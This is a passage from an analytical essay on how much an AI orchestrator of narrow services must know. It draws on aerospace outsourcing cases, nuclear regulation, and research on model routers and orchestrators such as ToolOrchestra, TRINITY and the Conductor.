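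However, the depth varied from part to part. Company C wrote the core software that governs the engine, but only set the requirements for the software that detects faults and exchanges signals with the rest of the aircraft. In some engine programmes, it also did more of the work than it needed to so that it would keep the ability to do it.

The gearbox is stronger evidence that buyers need to understand what they buy, because it seemed to be a part they could safely leave to suppliers. An engine's external gearbox had relied on the same stable technologies for about twenty years. Its connections to the engine were well understood, and engine makers could leave both design and production to competent suppliers, which they did. Then the Boeing 777 required much larger engines. In 1997, gearbox bearings in one maker's engines seized for lack of lubrication, grounding the Airbus A330s of Cathay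 Pacific and Dragonair. Another airline suspended some transatlantic flights after detectors found debris from gearbox bearings.

Companies A and C had the gearbox problems. Company C had used an ordinary contract, and its technical director told Prencipe, "We kept outsourcing gearboxes, and we have lost the ability to integrate them!" Company A had the problems even though it had worked in partnership with its supplier, with the two development teams in the same place. Company B, whose supplier was inside its own group, didn't have them. Prencipe concluded that a buyer needs some minimum technical knowledge of a part even when the technology is stable, the interface is clear and the supplier is a close partner.

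He supported this with a measure of specialization, which divides a firm's share of the industry's gearbox patents by its share of all the industry's patents. A firm with 10% of the gearbox patents and 20% of the total would score 0.5. Between 1987 and 1996 company C's score fell below 1 and company B's rose. Company A's was also below 1 but had stayed about the same, which is poor evidence that it had lost anything. Patents also record inventions, and a firm may understand a gearbox well without inventing one. Above all, there were only three companies, and the one that did well also owned its supplier. Ownership may have helped for other reasons, such as making it easier to demand changes.

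*Technological Change from Analog to Digital*, by Yuichiro Mukai (2014), disputes part of the control-system story. Brusoni, Prencipe and Pavitt had linked looser ties between engine makers and suppliers to the arrival of digital control in the early 1980s. Mukai pointed out that electronics had already been entering control systems gradually during the supposedly hydromechanical period. He also found that engines improved in the 1960s and 1970s, control systems in the 1980s, and engines again in the 1990s. On this view, neither the speed of change nor the predictability of interactions explains why the ties loosened when they did. This weakens the general theory, but not the observation that company C learned about parts it never made.

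The basic layout of cars has been stable for a long time, but nobody fully understands how the body, chassis, engine and drive-train combine to produce noise and vibration at different speeds. Carmakers therefore keep some expertise in parts they have entirely outsourced. Brusoni and Prencipe (2001), in *Managing Knowledge in Loosely Coupled Networks*, also cite Fujitsu, which relied on outside suppliers for its hard disk drives, as its competitors did, but unlike them kept up its research on the components and the whole system. When a new kind of reading head changed how the components interacted, Fujitsu handled the change best.

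Brusoni and Prencipe called such companies systems integrators, meaning firms that design a product and assemble it from parts made largely by others. They proposed that how much an integrator has to know depends on whether the interactions between parts are predictable and how fast the parts' technology changes.

| | Predictable interactions | Unpredictable interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Slow change | Buy standard parts and assemble them (personal computers) | Buy parts but keep broad knowledge in-house (cars) |
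| Fast change | Buy parts but keep broad knowledge in-house (pharmaceuticals) | Make the parts, or tie suppliers very closely (mobile phone systems) |

Only in the top left corner can a buyer do without knowledge of the parts. Personal computers are an odd example of slow change, because processors improved enormously while people kept assembling computers from standard parts. A good interface may therefore make up for much of the change behind it, as Parnas would have expected. Brusoni and Prencipe thought that a good interface wasn't enough for most complex products. In *Unpacking the Black Box of Modularity* (2001), which covers aircraft engines and chemical plants, they argued that dividing a product into modules doesn't by itself coordinate the knowledge behind them, and that somebody has to do this actively.

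They also described how an integrator that cuts too much loses the ability to define the overall problem it wants its suppliers to help solve. The suppliers then stop deferring to it because they no longer assume it knows what it's doing. An orchestrator wouldn't get such a warning, because an AI worker will usually carry out a poor assignment without complaint.

The finding most favourable to step 4 comes from *Exploring the Miracle*, in which Acha, Brusoni and Prencipe used patents to trace the knowledge behind airframes and aircraft instruments. They concluded that systems integrators need broader knowledge than the other firms involved, while their suppliers have deeper knowledge. But the integrators' knowledge is broad only within aeronautics. An aircraft manufacturer knows about structures, electronics and materials, whereas a generalist in the sense of step 4 must also know about unrelated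 fields such as tax law and medicine.

### Boeing and the nuclear regulator

Before the 787, Boeing usually gave its suppliers detailed designs to follow. For the 787, it asked its main partners to design large sections of the aircraft as well as build them, and some of the partners passed work on to subcontractors. Sections arrived at the assembly plant incomplete. Boeing had planned to deliver the first aircraft in 2008 but delivered it in September 2011. In the meantime, it bought the South Carolina factory of Vought, one of the partners, which made part of the fuselage.

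Jim Albaugh, who then ran Boeing's commercial aircraft business, said in 2011 that the company had given work to firms with no experience with this sort of technology and hadn't supervised them well enough. Lack of knowledge was only part of the problem. Boeing had plenty of engineers who understood aircraft, but it had arranged the work so that they saw too little of it. A shortage of fasteners and a strike in 2008 also contributed to the delay. For an AI system, the corresponding failure would be an orchestrator that has enough structural knowledge to catch a mistake but receives only a one-line summary from the structural service, so broader knowledge wouldn't help.

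In its guidance, the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects a company licensed to operate a nuclear site to be an "intelligent customer" for any contracted work that could affect safety, because the company remains responsible for the site's safety whoever does the work. The licensee should know why it needs the work, specify what it wants, supervise the contractor and review the results technically. It should also employ enough people who understand the plant, its hazards and the reasons for believing it is safe.

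The reasoning is that a contractor may be expert in welding or computer modelling without knowing how the plant depends on the weld or the model. The licensee doesn't have to match the welder's skill, but it has to recognize when a proposed change to the weld matters elsewhere in the plant. Because this is a rule rather than a finding, it isn't evidence that ignorant customers fail. It shows how much a regulator thinks a customer should understand when a mistake could be disastrous, which is much more than which contractor has a good record. Like the aircraft manufacturers, a licensee needs this understanding for only one kind of system.

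### Skill in place of understanding

A buyer that lacks understanding may be able to compensate by using a better supplier. Steven Postrel's "Islands of Shared Knowledge" (2002) models this with specialists who solve a problem together, such as designers and manufacturers. Each side can invest in its own skill or in understanding the other's field, and Postrel showed that these investments can substitute for each other. A designer who understands manufacturing avoids asking for things the factory can't make, while a very capable factory can make almost anything an ignorant designer asks for.

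A simple formula, which is not Postrel's own, shows how this works. Let s be the chance that the factory can make a given design. Let u be the chance that the designer, when a design is impossible to make, recognizes this and replaces it with one that works. The chance of success is then:

s + (1 − s)u

If the factory can make 60% of designs and the designer understands nothing about manufacturing, they succeed 60% of the time. If the designer learns enough to catch half of the impossible designs, they succeed 80% of the time. They could also reach 80% without teaching the designer anything, by improving the factory until it can make 80% of designs. If the factory can already make 98%, the same understanding raises the success rate by only one percentage point, to 99%.

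Shared understanding is most useful where specialists often fail at what others ask of them, where those failures are expensive or come to light late, and where the understanding is easy to acquire. Elsewhere it's mostly wasted effort. Postrel thought the result would be the pattern in his title, islands of shared knowledge among specialists who otherwise know little about one another's work. The larger engines may have created the need for such an island, because for a while the gearbox suppliers could no longer make whatever the engine makers asked for.

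Someone who builds a set of AI services can make the same trade. They could improve the structural simulation so that it rejects a vague description of rust and requests the remaining thickness of the steel in millimetres, rather than give the orchestrator more knowledge of structures. That moves the understanding into the simulation, which then needs a little knowledge of inspection. This matters a good deal for the argument about safety, because it replaces one component that has some knowledge of every field with many components that each have some knowledge of their neighbours.

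Skill can't always replace understanding. In the bridge example, both services do their jobs perfectly, but the traffic forecast and the simulation are inconsistent about the trucks. Making either service better at its job wouldn't help, because the mistake is in the connection between them. It can be corrected only if at least one component has the information that the simulation depends on the trucks.

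### Which services are like steel

These cases suggest that a buyer can most safely stay ignorant when the interface is stable, the buyer can check the result without the seller's expertise, the part interacts weakly with other parts, and the technology changes slowly. The gearbox had met at least the first and last of these conditions for twenty years, but it failed when somebody enlarged the engine around it. A good record shows that the conditions held in the past, but a change elsewhere in the product can end them.

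In the bridge example, the cost service is most like steel. It takes a list of materials and labour and returns a total cost, which the council can compare with the cost of other bridges. A 10% error in the price of paint doesn't affect the bridge's strength. The orchestrator needs hardly any knowledge of construction economics to use the service. The contract service is similar as long as the council uses a standard form, but less so if the contract must specify who pays when the builders find more corrosion than expected, because the right clause then depends on how reliable the inspection was.

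The inspection and the simulation are much less like steel. Suppose the orchestrator has handled two hundred bridges, all resting on many parallel beams. If one beam corrodes, its neighbours can take over some of its load, so the orchestrator has learned to pass on the average thickness of the steel. The ninety-year-old bridge, however, is a truss, a framework in which the loss of a single member may bring down the whole span. The simulation now needs the thickness at the worst point of each important member. Because the services are the same and the figure is still in millimetres, the average would pass through the interface without an error message. Sending it would repeat Kasper's mistake with the gap mechanism. To avoid this, the orchestrator would have to know that trusses and parallel beams fail differently, though it wouldn't have to be able to run a structural analysis.

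Updates to a service create a separate problem. The developer of the inspection service may replace its model with one that finds more cracks but also mistakes more water stains for cracks. Parnas's principle, that nobody else should need to know about such a change, holds for the output's format but not for its error rate, which the format doesn't show and which affects the simulation's result. The traffic forecast may be the worst of the five services, because the council can't check it for years and it interacts with both the repair method and the simulation.

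Step 2 is therefore true of only some calls. Calls to the inspection, simulation and traffic services use outside knowledge in Cohen and Levinthal's sense, but calls to the cost service hardly do. Step 4 is therefore too broad, because an orchestrator needs related knowledge only in the fields where the conditions fail. What it needs there may be closer to knowing the difference between a truss and a beam than to having an engineering degree, though the engine makers' experience suggests that it will sometimes need more.

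The orchestrator also does not always have to supply this knowledge itself. Parnas's storage module contains no information about indexes, because a programmer thought about indexes in advance and designed the interface accordingly. Similarly, a bridge engineer could define one set of required measurements for trusses and another for parallel beams, and an orchestrator could follow the right one without understanding either. This works for combinations of services that somebody has foreseen, but a comprehensive set of services, which can add a new one whenever a task requires it, will regularly produce unforeseen combinations.

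## Choosing which service to call

In the bridge example, choosing services seems to need less expertise than the orchestrator's other jobs. A city clerk who knows nothing about corrosion may still have knowledge of who knows what, such as which firm did good work on the last bridge.

The psychologist Daniel Wegner used the term transactive memory for the way couples divide up what they remember. One partner may keep track of birthdays and the other of the car's servicing, and each needs only to know when to ask the other. In 1991 Wegner, Erber and Raymond asked pairs of people to memorize facts from different fields. Dating couples remembered more than pairs of strangers when they could divide the facts as they liked, but less when the experimenters told each partner which fields to remember. The imposed scheme apparently interfered with the one they already had. An orchestrator could have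 similar trouble if somebody replaces its workers and it keeps using the old directory.

### Matching by closeness

Drexler expected software to match tasks to services. His proposal relies on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent things such as sentences or pictures. Similar things get similar lists. Every task and every service would have an embedding in the same space. Developers would train the task and service embeddings together, so that the services closest to a task are the ones likely to do it well. The numbers would encode, for example, whether the task involves vision or language, what form the output should take and how quickly the client needs it.

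A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they have nothing in common. Suppose each list has only two numbers, for how much a task involves pictures and how much it involves mechanics. A request to find corroded beams is (4, 3), the inspection service is (5, 0) and the simulation is (0, 5). To compare two lists, one multiplies them number by number, adds the results and divides by the product of their geometric lengths, each of which is 5 here. The request's similarity is (4 × 5 + 3 × 0) / 25 = 0.8 to the inspection service and 15 / 25 = 0.6 to the simulation, so the request goes to the inspection service. Real embeddings have tens to thousands of numbers, few of which have such a simple meaning.

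Drexler thought the method could handle a very large number of services because online shops already used something like it. Alibaba recommended products this way with billions of items and customers. He pictured services as tiles covering the space of possible tasks. A broad service is a large tile, and a gap between tiles is a task that no service covers. Services that develop new services take on such tasks, but they are slower and cost more.

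Such a matcher can't do any of the work it assigns. For example, it can place a request near the inspection service without being able to recognize corrosion. But its embedding space has to represent tasks from every field, so it is broad, though it can tell little more than what a request is about. If selection needs nothing more, step 4 holds only for a very weak kind of generalist. Drexler offered the idea as a direction for experiments and supported it with examples from other uses of embeddings, not with tests on AI services.

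### Learning from results

Developers have since built many such matchers, which they call routers. A router receives a request and sends it to one of several language models. Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company trained the router in its product Fugu. It ran every worker several times on each question in a large collection with known answers, and recorded how often each worker was right. It then converted the success rates into target probabilities:

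pⱼ = exp(rⱼ / τ) / Σ exp(rₖ / τ)

Here rⱼ is worker j's success rate on the question, the sum runs over all the workers, and τ controls how strongly the targets favour the best worker. Suppose three workers get a question right 90%, 60% and 0% of the time. If τ is 0.3, the targets are about 70.5%, 26% and 3.5%. The router learns to predict these targets from the question alone, with no information about how the workers reach their answers. It can therefore learn which workers tend to get a question right without learning to answer it. However, measuring the success rates requires correct answers, which the city lacks for its traffic forecasts.

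An even simpler router uses k-nearest neighbours. It stores past questions and each worker's results, finds the stored questions closest to the new one, and picks the worker that did best on those. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Routing Plateau*, compared 21 routers on five benchmarks and found this one among the leaders on each. It averaged 76.95% correct, against 77.01% for the top method.

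All the routers were far less accurate than a perfect router, which would always pick a worker that has the right answer if there is one. Even the best fell short by 10.6 to 29.4 percentage points, depending on the benchmark. Lu and colleagues found that routers mostly learn which models are good overall, and keep choosing those models even on questions that only a few others can answer. Using thirteen times as many training questions, a larger model to read them and more thorough training together raised accuracy by only 1.24 points on average.

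In *LLMRouterBench*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with 33 models and 21 sets of questions. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) collects their averages for the part of the study that used small models of similar size.

| Way of choosing a model | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| At random | 48.79 |
| The best single model for everything | 68.01 |
| The best router | 71.94 |
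| The best model for each set of questions | 73.10 |
| Perfect choice for each question | 91.64 |

Someone who knew only which set each question came from and which model did best on that set would have beaten every router. Li and colleagues concluded that much of a router's advantage may come from coarse distinctions, such as telling mathematics from programming, and telling them apart takes very little knowledge of either.

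The other 18.5 points depend on differences between individual questions. Some of this is luck, because one of twenty models will often guess correctly. But when Lu and colleagues took ten answers from each of nine models and counted only the majority result, about 93% of the gap between the best router and perfect choice remained. Knowledge of the field might help. An engineer who reads a question about a truss may realize that the usual simulation handles trusses badly, but a router can't take this into account unless its records reflect it. Nobody has shown that a more knowledgeable router would close the gap, though, and Lu and colleagues instead suggest letting the candidate models start on the question and choosing between them based on their partial work.

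### ToolOrchestra

A router usually makes one choice per question, while an orchestrator keeps choosing as results come in. *ToolOrchestra* (Su, Diao and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a small model could act as an orchestrator. The team, mostly at the chip company NVIDIA, started with Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters. The orchestrator could call web search, a search of local documents, a program that runs code, and other language models, including specialists in mathematics or programming and generalists such as OpenAI's GPT-5. It has up to 50 turns, and in each one it reasons about what it needs, calls a tool and reads the result.

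Su and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning. The reward for an attempt is:

R = M · P if the final answer is right, and 0 if it is wrong

M lists whether the answer was right, what the attempt cost, how long it took and how often it called each tool. The training program rescales each entry to run from 0 to 1 across a batch of attempts, with the cheapest attempt getting 1 for cost and the fastest getting 1 for time. P lists how much the user cares about each entry, also from 0 to 1. The dot means multiplying the matching entries and adding the results.

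Suppose a user gives full weight to correctness and cost, and none to anything else. The model makes three attempts at a question. The first is right and costs 10 cents, the second is right and costs 20 cents, and the third is wrong and costs 50 cents. The first scores 1 + 1 = 2. The second scores 1 + 0.75 = 1.75, because its cost is three quarters of the way from the highest to the lowest. The third scores 0. Training then makes the behaviour in the two above-average attempts more likely.

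The weights can also reflect a preference for particular tools. In one example, an employee with confidential files does not want to send anything to outside companies, so the weights favour local search and models the employer can run on its own machines.

On every training task, Su and colleagues offered the model a random subset of the tools and varied the prices. A model that always had the same tools could have learned to call GPT-5 for every hard question, which would be useless to someone without access to GPT-5. They also gave the model a written description of each worker model it could call, which they produced by running the worker on ten random training tasks and having another model summarize its strengths and weaknesses. Qwen3-32B's description, for example, lists it as strong in biology but unreliable on exact chemical names. These descriptions form a directory of who knows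 what, though ten tasks are few for such detailed judgments.

Su and colleagues' main test was the text-only part of Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very difficult questions from many academic fields.

| Orchestrator | What it could call | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained 8B model | Basic tools and other models | 37.1 |
| GPT-5 | Basic tools | 35.1 |
| Untrained 8B model | Basic tools and other models | 30.6 |
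| GPT-5 | Basic tools and other models | 21.2 |
| Untrained 8B model | Basic tools | 4.7 |

The trained model also cost less, averaging 9.2 cents per question over this exam and a second benchmark, compared with 30.2 cents for GPT-5 with basic tools.

Access to other models raised the untrained 8B model's score by 25.9 points, and training raised it by another 6.5. So most of the improvement came from the other models, which presumably also supplied most of the knowledge needed for the exam.

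Broad knowledge evidently doesn't guarantee good choices about which model to call. GPT-5 scored much lower when it orchestrated other models than when it had only basic tools. Across three benchmarks, it called its smaller relative GPT-5-mini 5.6 times per problem and another copy of itself 2.7 times, and hardly used the other models. In an earlier trial on 300 exam questions, it chose one of those two 98% of the time. Su and colleagues treat this as a bias, but they had told GPT-5 to keep costs down in that trial, which may explain some of its preference for the cheaper model.

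It is harder to tell from this experiment whether good choices require any broad knowledge, because Qwen3-8B learned from text on a huge range of subjects. It scores only 3.2% on the exam without tools, but it can probably identify the subject of most questions. This makes it a shallow generalist, much like Drexler's matcher.

Su and colleagues then replaced the language models with ones not used in the orchestrator's training, including Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o, and wrote new descriptions in the same way. The trained orchestrator scored 22.0 on the exam, compared with 17.8 for Claude Opus 4.1, the next best orchestrator, and 12.6 for the untrained 8B model. The trained orchestrator's skill at choosing therefore carried over to unfamiliar models. But its score fell by 15 points, which again shows how much depended on the models it called. On FRAMES, a benchmark whose questions require facts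 from several Wikipedia articles, its score fell only from 76.3 to 73.8, perhaps because the search tools stayed the same.

For the argument about AI services, the main limit of this study is that the trained orchestrator relied mostly on generalists. It called other language models about 4.9 times per problem, and about 4.6 of those calls went to GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-32B, all of which are generalists. It almost never called the models that specialize in mathematics or programming. An orchestrator that can send GPT-5 a question about medieval land law doesn't have to work out whether it needs a historian, a lawyer or a translator of Latin. Su and colleagues showed that a small orchestrator can direct broad workers, but not that it can direct the narrow ones Drexler's model would require. The system still contains broad models, which bears on the safety argument even if the orchestrator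 itself has little breadth.

### Smaller coordinators

*TRINITY* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) used an even smaller coordinator, with about 0.6 billion parameters, and trained fewer than 20,000 of the system's parameters. The coordinator reads the question and the work so far, but the system discards any text it writes. Instead, a simple added layer uses the coordinator's internal state to choose one of seven workers and one of three roles: planning, doing the work or checking it. The coordinator therefore doesn't need to be good at any of these roles.

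The training method creates many slightly different versions of the added numbers, tries each on real questions and averages them, giving more weight to the versions that did well. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the finished system solved 86.2%, compared with 83.8% for GPT-5, its best worker on that test. It also matched or beat every worker on each of four benchmarks that it hadn't trained on, though by small margins. On a 30-question mathematics contest, it led the best worker by one question.

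Xu and colleagues also found that a very simple classifier could use the coordinator's internal states to identify, without error, which of the four training benchmarks a question came from. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that routers mostly recognize the kind of question. Recognizing it was still useful, because the complete system averaged 70.44 on those benchmarks, compared with 65.95 when it assigned the roles but always used GPT-5.

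Sakana AI, where most of the TRINITY team worked, based Fugu on this design. The faster version of Fugu drops the roles and only picks a worker. *Introducing Fugu Max and Fugu Ultra v2* (2026) announced a version that draws on Sakana AI's largest pool so far of open and specialized models. That is closer to Drexler's picture, but the published scores are for the whole system, so they don't show how much the specialized models contributed.

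### How much the choice matters

When all the models are generalists, it may hardly matter which one gets a question. Companies now sell routing as a service, and OpenAI built a router into GPT-5. Wang, White and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided*, tested six commercial routers, including those of Microsoft Azure and OpenRouter, on 800 questions. They compared each router with a random choice between the cheap Gemini 3.7 Flash and the more expensive Opus 5, adjusting the odds to match the router's total cost. None of the routers did better than the random choice, and one setting did 10.5 points worse. A router they designed to avoid the faults they had found didn't beat random choice either. They concluded that models differ too little in what they are good at for a router to improve results by choosing between them.

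Wang and colleagues also showed why sending the hardest questions to the strongest model has little benefit. In a standard statistical model of tests, the chance of a right answer is 1 / (1 + e^(d − a)), where a is the model's ability and d is the question's difficulty. If two models have abilities of 2 and 0, then at a difficulty of 1 the stronger one is right 73% of the time and the weaker one 27%, a difference of 46 points. At a difficulty of 5, both nearly always fail, and the difference is only 4 points. A router designed to get the most right answers per dollar will therefore spend more on moderately hard questions than on the hardest ones.

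That is sensible when all questions matter equally, but in the bridge example they don't. An error in the load calculation could kill people, while an error in the contract's wording would probably just cost money. A router trained only on benchmark scores would not take this difference into account. The orchestrator can choose to spend more on the load calculation only if it can identify what depends on the result or somebody supplies that information.

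The five bridge services also differ much more than Gemini and Opus do. A traffic forecaster can't simulate steel, so a random choice would usually be wrong, but the right choice should be easier to make, at least when the request is clear. *KALAVAI* (2026) provides some evidence for this from a single language model that combines specialists in different domains and has an internal router. Weighting the specialists equally made results 1.19% worse than the best specialist alone. A very simple trained router made them 7.70% better, almost exactly as good as sending each domain's text to its own specialist, and a more elaborate router reached 7.72%. These specialists are parts of one model, so they are only a rough stand-in for separate services, but the result suggests that a simple router can be enough when the workers are narrow and their fields are distinct.

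### Records and self-descriptions

An orchestrator would do better to read a service's record than to ask the service what it is good at, because language models seem to be poor at answering that question. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared models' predictions about their own behaviour in evaluations with what they actually did. The correlation was 0.04 when the models had only an abstract description of the evaluation, and 0.19 when they could also read their own measured history. A different model, Claude Sonnet 4, reached 0.28 from the same history, so even the record supports only weak predictions.

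*Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) reports a similar result for knowledge questions. Given only the question, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B were about equally good at predicting whether Qwen would answer correctly, and about equally good at predicting whether Llama would. Qwen had an advantage when both models were also given the answer, which the paper attributes to Qwen's greater knowledge of the correct answers. Knowledge of the subject may thus matter less for choosing a worker than for judging its answers.

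Records are of little use for a new service, and a comprehensive set of services keeps gaining new ones. Wu and Lu's matcher deals with this by testing each worker on a fixed set of tasks, and Su and colleagues wrote descriptions from ten runs. Either method could miss that a new simulation fails on trusses, unless whoever chose the tasks knew to include a truss.

A router also needs a request that it can match. In Drexler's space, the service closest to the council's question might be the one that drafts contracts, and the lack of a foundations service would show up only once somebody asked about foundations. Benchmark questions avoid this problem because they are already fully stated. Su and colleagues' orchestrator had to write its own requests, but it could always pass most of a question to GPT-5. With narrow services, knowing what each service can do helps only after something has turned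 the client's question into tasks that fit them.

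## Dividing the task and writing the instructions

Turning a client's question into tasks that fit the services seems to require more knowledge than choosing among the services. Whoever divides the work has to identify the subproblems, work out how they depend on one another, and give each service the information it needs.

In the bridge example, metal fatigue shows the difficulty. Steel that easily holds the heaviest truck can still crack after enough lighter ones have crossed, because each crossing strains it slightly and small cracks grow. The council asked only whether to reinforce the bridge, so the orchestrator has to recognize that fatigue is a separate problem from strength and depends on traffic. It also has to ask the traffic service for the number of trucks in each weight class, which the simulation needs and the service may not supply unless asked. Fatigue damage grows roughly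 with the cube of the load, so a 40-tonne truck does about eight times as much damage as a 20-tonne one. Five hundred 40-tonne trucks weigh the same in total as a thousand 20-tonne trucks but do four times the damage. A forecast of vehicles per day, or even of tonnes per day, is therefore nearly useless.

None of this requires being able to run a fatigue analysis, and an engineer could write it all in a few sentences. But it is much more specific than knowing that bridges carry traffic.

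### The Conductor

The coordinator in TRINITY writes nothing that its workers read, but Sakana AI also trained a coordinator, the Conductor, whose whole job is to write for its workers. *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor* (Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues, 2025) describes this seven-billion-parameter model. The Conductor reads a question and writes a plan of up to five steps before any worker starts. The plan consists of three lists: the worker for each step, the instruction for that worker, and the earlier results it may read. The last worker's answer goes straight to the user.

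In one example, the question is how much more Pam pays than Susan for tickets priced at $20 each. Susan buys four at a 25% discount, and Pam buys five at 30% off. The Conductor assigns Susan's cost to one worker and Pam's to another, and neither sees the other's work. A third worker receives both results, $60 and $70, and subtracts. The instructions for the first two workers omit the $20 price, so they work only if those workers can get it from the original question.

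Nielsen and colleagues trained the Conductor by reinforcement learning on 960 problems in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and reasoning. For each problem, the Conductor wrote 64 plans, and the training program ran them with real workers. A plan scored 1 if the final answer was right, 0.5 if it was wrong, and 0 if the program couldn't read the lists. As with ToolOrchestra, training then favoured plans that scored above the average for the same problem. If four plans scored 1, 1, 0.5 and 0, for example, the average would be 0.625, so training would discourage the unreadable plan much more than the wrong one. To learn what a good instruction looks like, the Conductor had only these scores and its prompt, which contained a general description of the job and four example plans.

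The Conductor had seven workers, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, and scored higher than any of them on every benchmark tested.

| Benchmark | Conductor (%) | Best single model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 87.5 | 84.8 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 93.3 | 90.8 (GPT-5) |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 83.93 | 82.90 (GPT-5) |
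| BigCodeBench (programming) | 37.86 | 37.51 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| Average of all seven benchmarks | 77.27 | 74.78 (GPT-5) |

These leads are real but small. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so a lead of 2.7 points is about five questions. Dividing the task accounts for only part of the improvement. When Nielsen and colleagues made GPT-5 do every step, the system scored 82.6 on GPQA Diamond, against 82.3 for GPT-5 alone. Nearly all the improvement over GPT-5 on that benchmark came from having other models to call.

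Nielsen and colleagues tested the instructions more directly by retraining the Conductor without them. It still chose the workers and decided what each could read, but every worker received the same instruction to solve the user's question. With tight limits on how much the workers could write, the score on LiveCodeBench fell from 64.3 to 58.6. On the other three benchmarks tested, it fell by less than one point. They think the programming problems differ because they have many constraints and formatting rules, whereas the other questions are usually a few sentences long and a worker can simply answer them.

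The most relevant comparison for step 4 is between the 3B and 7B versions of Conductor, which Nielsen and colleagues trained in the same way and tested on LiveCodeBench. By the end of training, both versions divided their calls among the three strongest worker models in the same proportions. The 7B version still scored higher, which they attribute to better instructions. If they are right, a model can be too small to write good instructions even when it is large enough to choose workers well.

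In one example of a poor instruction, a user wants the result of a long calculation without any explanation. The 3B version passes this restriction on to the first worker, then asks a second worker to verify the solution. The second worker needs to see the reasoning to do that, so the restriction should have applied only to the last worker. Knowing more about mathematics or any other subject would probably not have prevented this mistake.

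The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the result. The 3B and 7B versions could use the workers in the same proportions but still assign the same step to different workers. Nielsen and colleagues also reached their explanation by reading the plans but did not test it, for example by giving the 3B version's workers the 7B version's instructions.

Nielsen and colleagues also tested much larger models in the Conductor's role without training them for it. On four benchmarks, GPT-5 averaged 60.0 when it directed all seven workers and 70.0 when it directed only the three strongest, one of which was GPT-5 itself. With those three workers, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 71.6 and the Conductor averaged 75.6. GPT-5 averages 72.2 working alone, so it did worse as a coordinator than by answering the questions itself. As in Su and colleagues' experiment, its broad knowledge didn't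 guarantee good coordination. Much of the trouble was its choice of workers. For example, it sometimes made a weak model the final checker, which then broke the required format. The prompt identifies the workers only by number, so GPT-5 probably had little basis for choosing well, whereas the Conductor had learned from thousands of attempts.

In some plans that Nielsen and colleagues list among their favourites, the Conductor has a stronger model, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, divide the task and direct the other models. A coordinator that delegates this work needs less knowledge, but only because a generalist does the work instead.

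The ordinary Conductor also commits to its whole plan before it sees any results. This would work badly for the bridge, where the choice of repair method depends on the inspection. Nielsen and colleagues therefore trained a version that can read the outcome and write a new plan. With the same tight limits on the workers, it raised the BigCodeBench score from 37.8 to 40.0 and the GPQA Diamond score from 81.3 to 82.3, and made no difference on AIME. When GPT-5 did unexpectedly badly on BigCodeBench, this version shifted work to Claude and Gemini. These modest gains may understate the value of replanning, because an exam question, unlike the bridge repair, contains everything the worker needs from the start.

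### What an instruction has to add

When the worker is a generalist and the question is complete, detailed instructions may add nothing. In *ODSA*, Meng and Zhang (2026) built an orchestrator that gives the whole question to several copies of the same model and suggests a different approach to each. It can then have another copy compare their answers. When they removed the suggestions on 50 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, accuracy stayed the same with one model, fell by 3.3 points with another and rose by 7.3 points with a third. With so few questions, the safest reading is that the suggestions had no consistent effect.

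Instructions can matter a great deal when they contain something the worker lacks. In *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance*, Orogat, Rostam and Mansour (2026) asked GPT-4o-mini, a small and old model, to write programs that make predictions from tables of data. Telling the model that it was a data scientist or an engineer had almost no effect, and asking it to plan first didn't help either. But when the prompt laid out a procedure based on how data scientists work, scores (out of 100, balancing false alarms against misses) rose from about 42 to between 96 and 100 on one dataset and from about 65 to about 95 on another. Scores also rose a lot on a third dataset and slightly on a fourth, but not on a fifth.

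Giving the model a tool that described the data, with no procedure, helped most on the third dataset, where the best score rose from 37 to 79, but did nothing for the two that had gained most from the procedure. Orogat and colleagues conclude that facts help when the obstacle is the data and a procedure helps when the obstacle is the method. That seems sensible, although they ran each arrangement only once. The perfect scores are also suspicious, because the task was to predict star ratings, which are rarely so predictable. The procedure may have led the programs to use a column that revealed the answer.

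A specialized service should already have procedures like these. If the orchestrator had to supply them, it would need real expertise in every field, and step 4 would be true in a strong form. A structural simulation, for example, should need only the facts about this bridge and the purpose of the calculation, which come from the client and the other services. The orchestrator therefore needs something closer to the architectural knowledge that Henderson and Clark described than to a specialist's training.

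A narrow service also depends more on complete instructions. If an instruction omits the ticket price, a generalist can look for it in the original question. The traffic forecaster might not be able to use the council's question at all, so it could not fill in anything missing from the request. The small effect of instructions in some of these experiments may therefore understate their importance for the services Drexler had in mind.

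### Strong planners and weak planners

Some AI systems separate the planner, which decides the steps, from the executor, which carries them out. Researchers can give the two roles to models of different strength and see in which role strength matters more.

*PEAR* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) did this with 84 office and household tasks, such as updating a rent payment or finding a restaurant in Paris for lunch. The planner can check the accounts, calendars or messages and reads a description of every tool, but it can't use the tools that do the work. It writes a plan, and the executor calls the tools. The tools are simple functions, such as one that schedules a payment, so they are about as narrow as a worker can be. They stay the same when the planner changes, so this is a fairly clean test of the planner, although the executor, a language model, still comes between the planner and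 the tools.

The fairest comparison starts with the same model in both roles and replaces one of them with a weaker model.

| Planner | Executor | Tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 40.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33.8 |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5-mini | 70.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5-nano | 71.8 |
| GPT-5-nano | GPT-5-mini | 48.7 |

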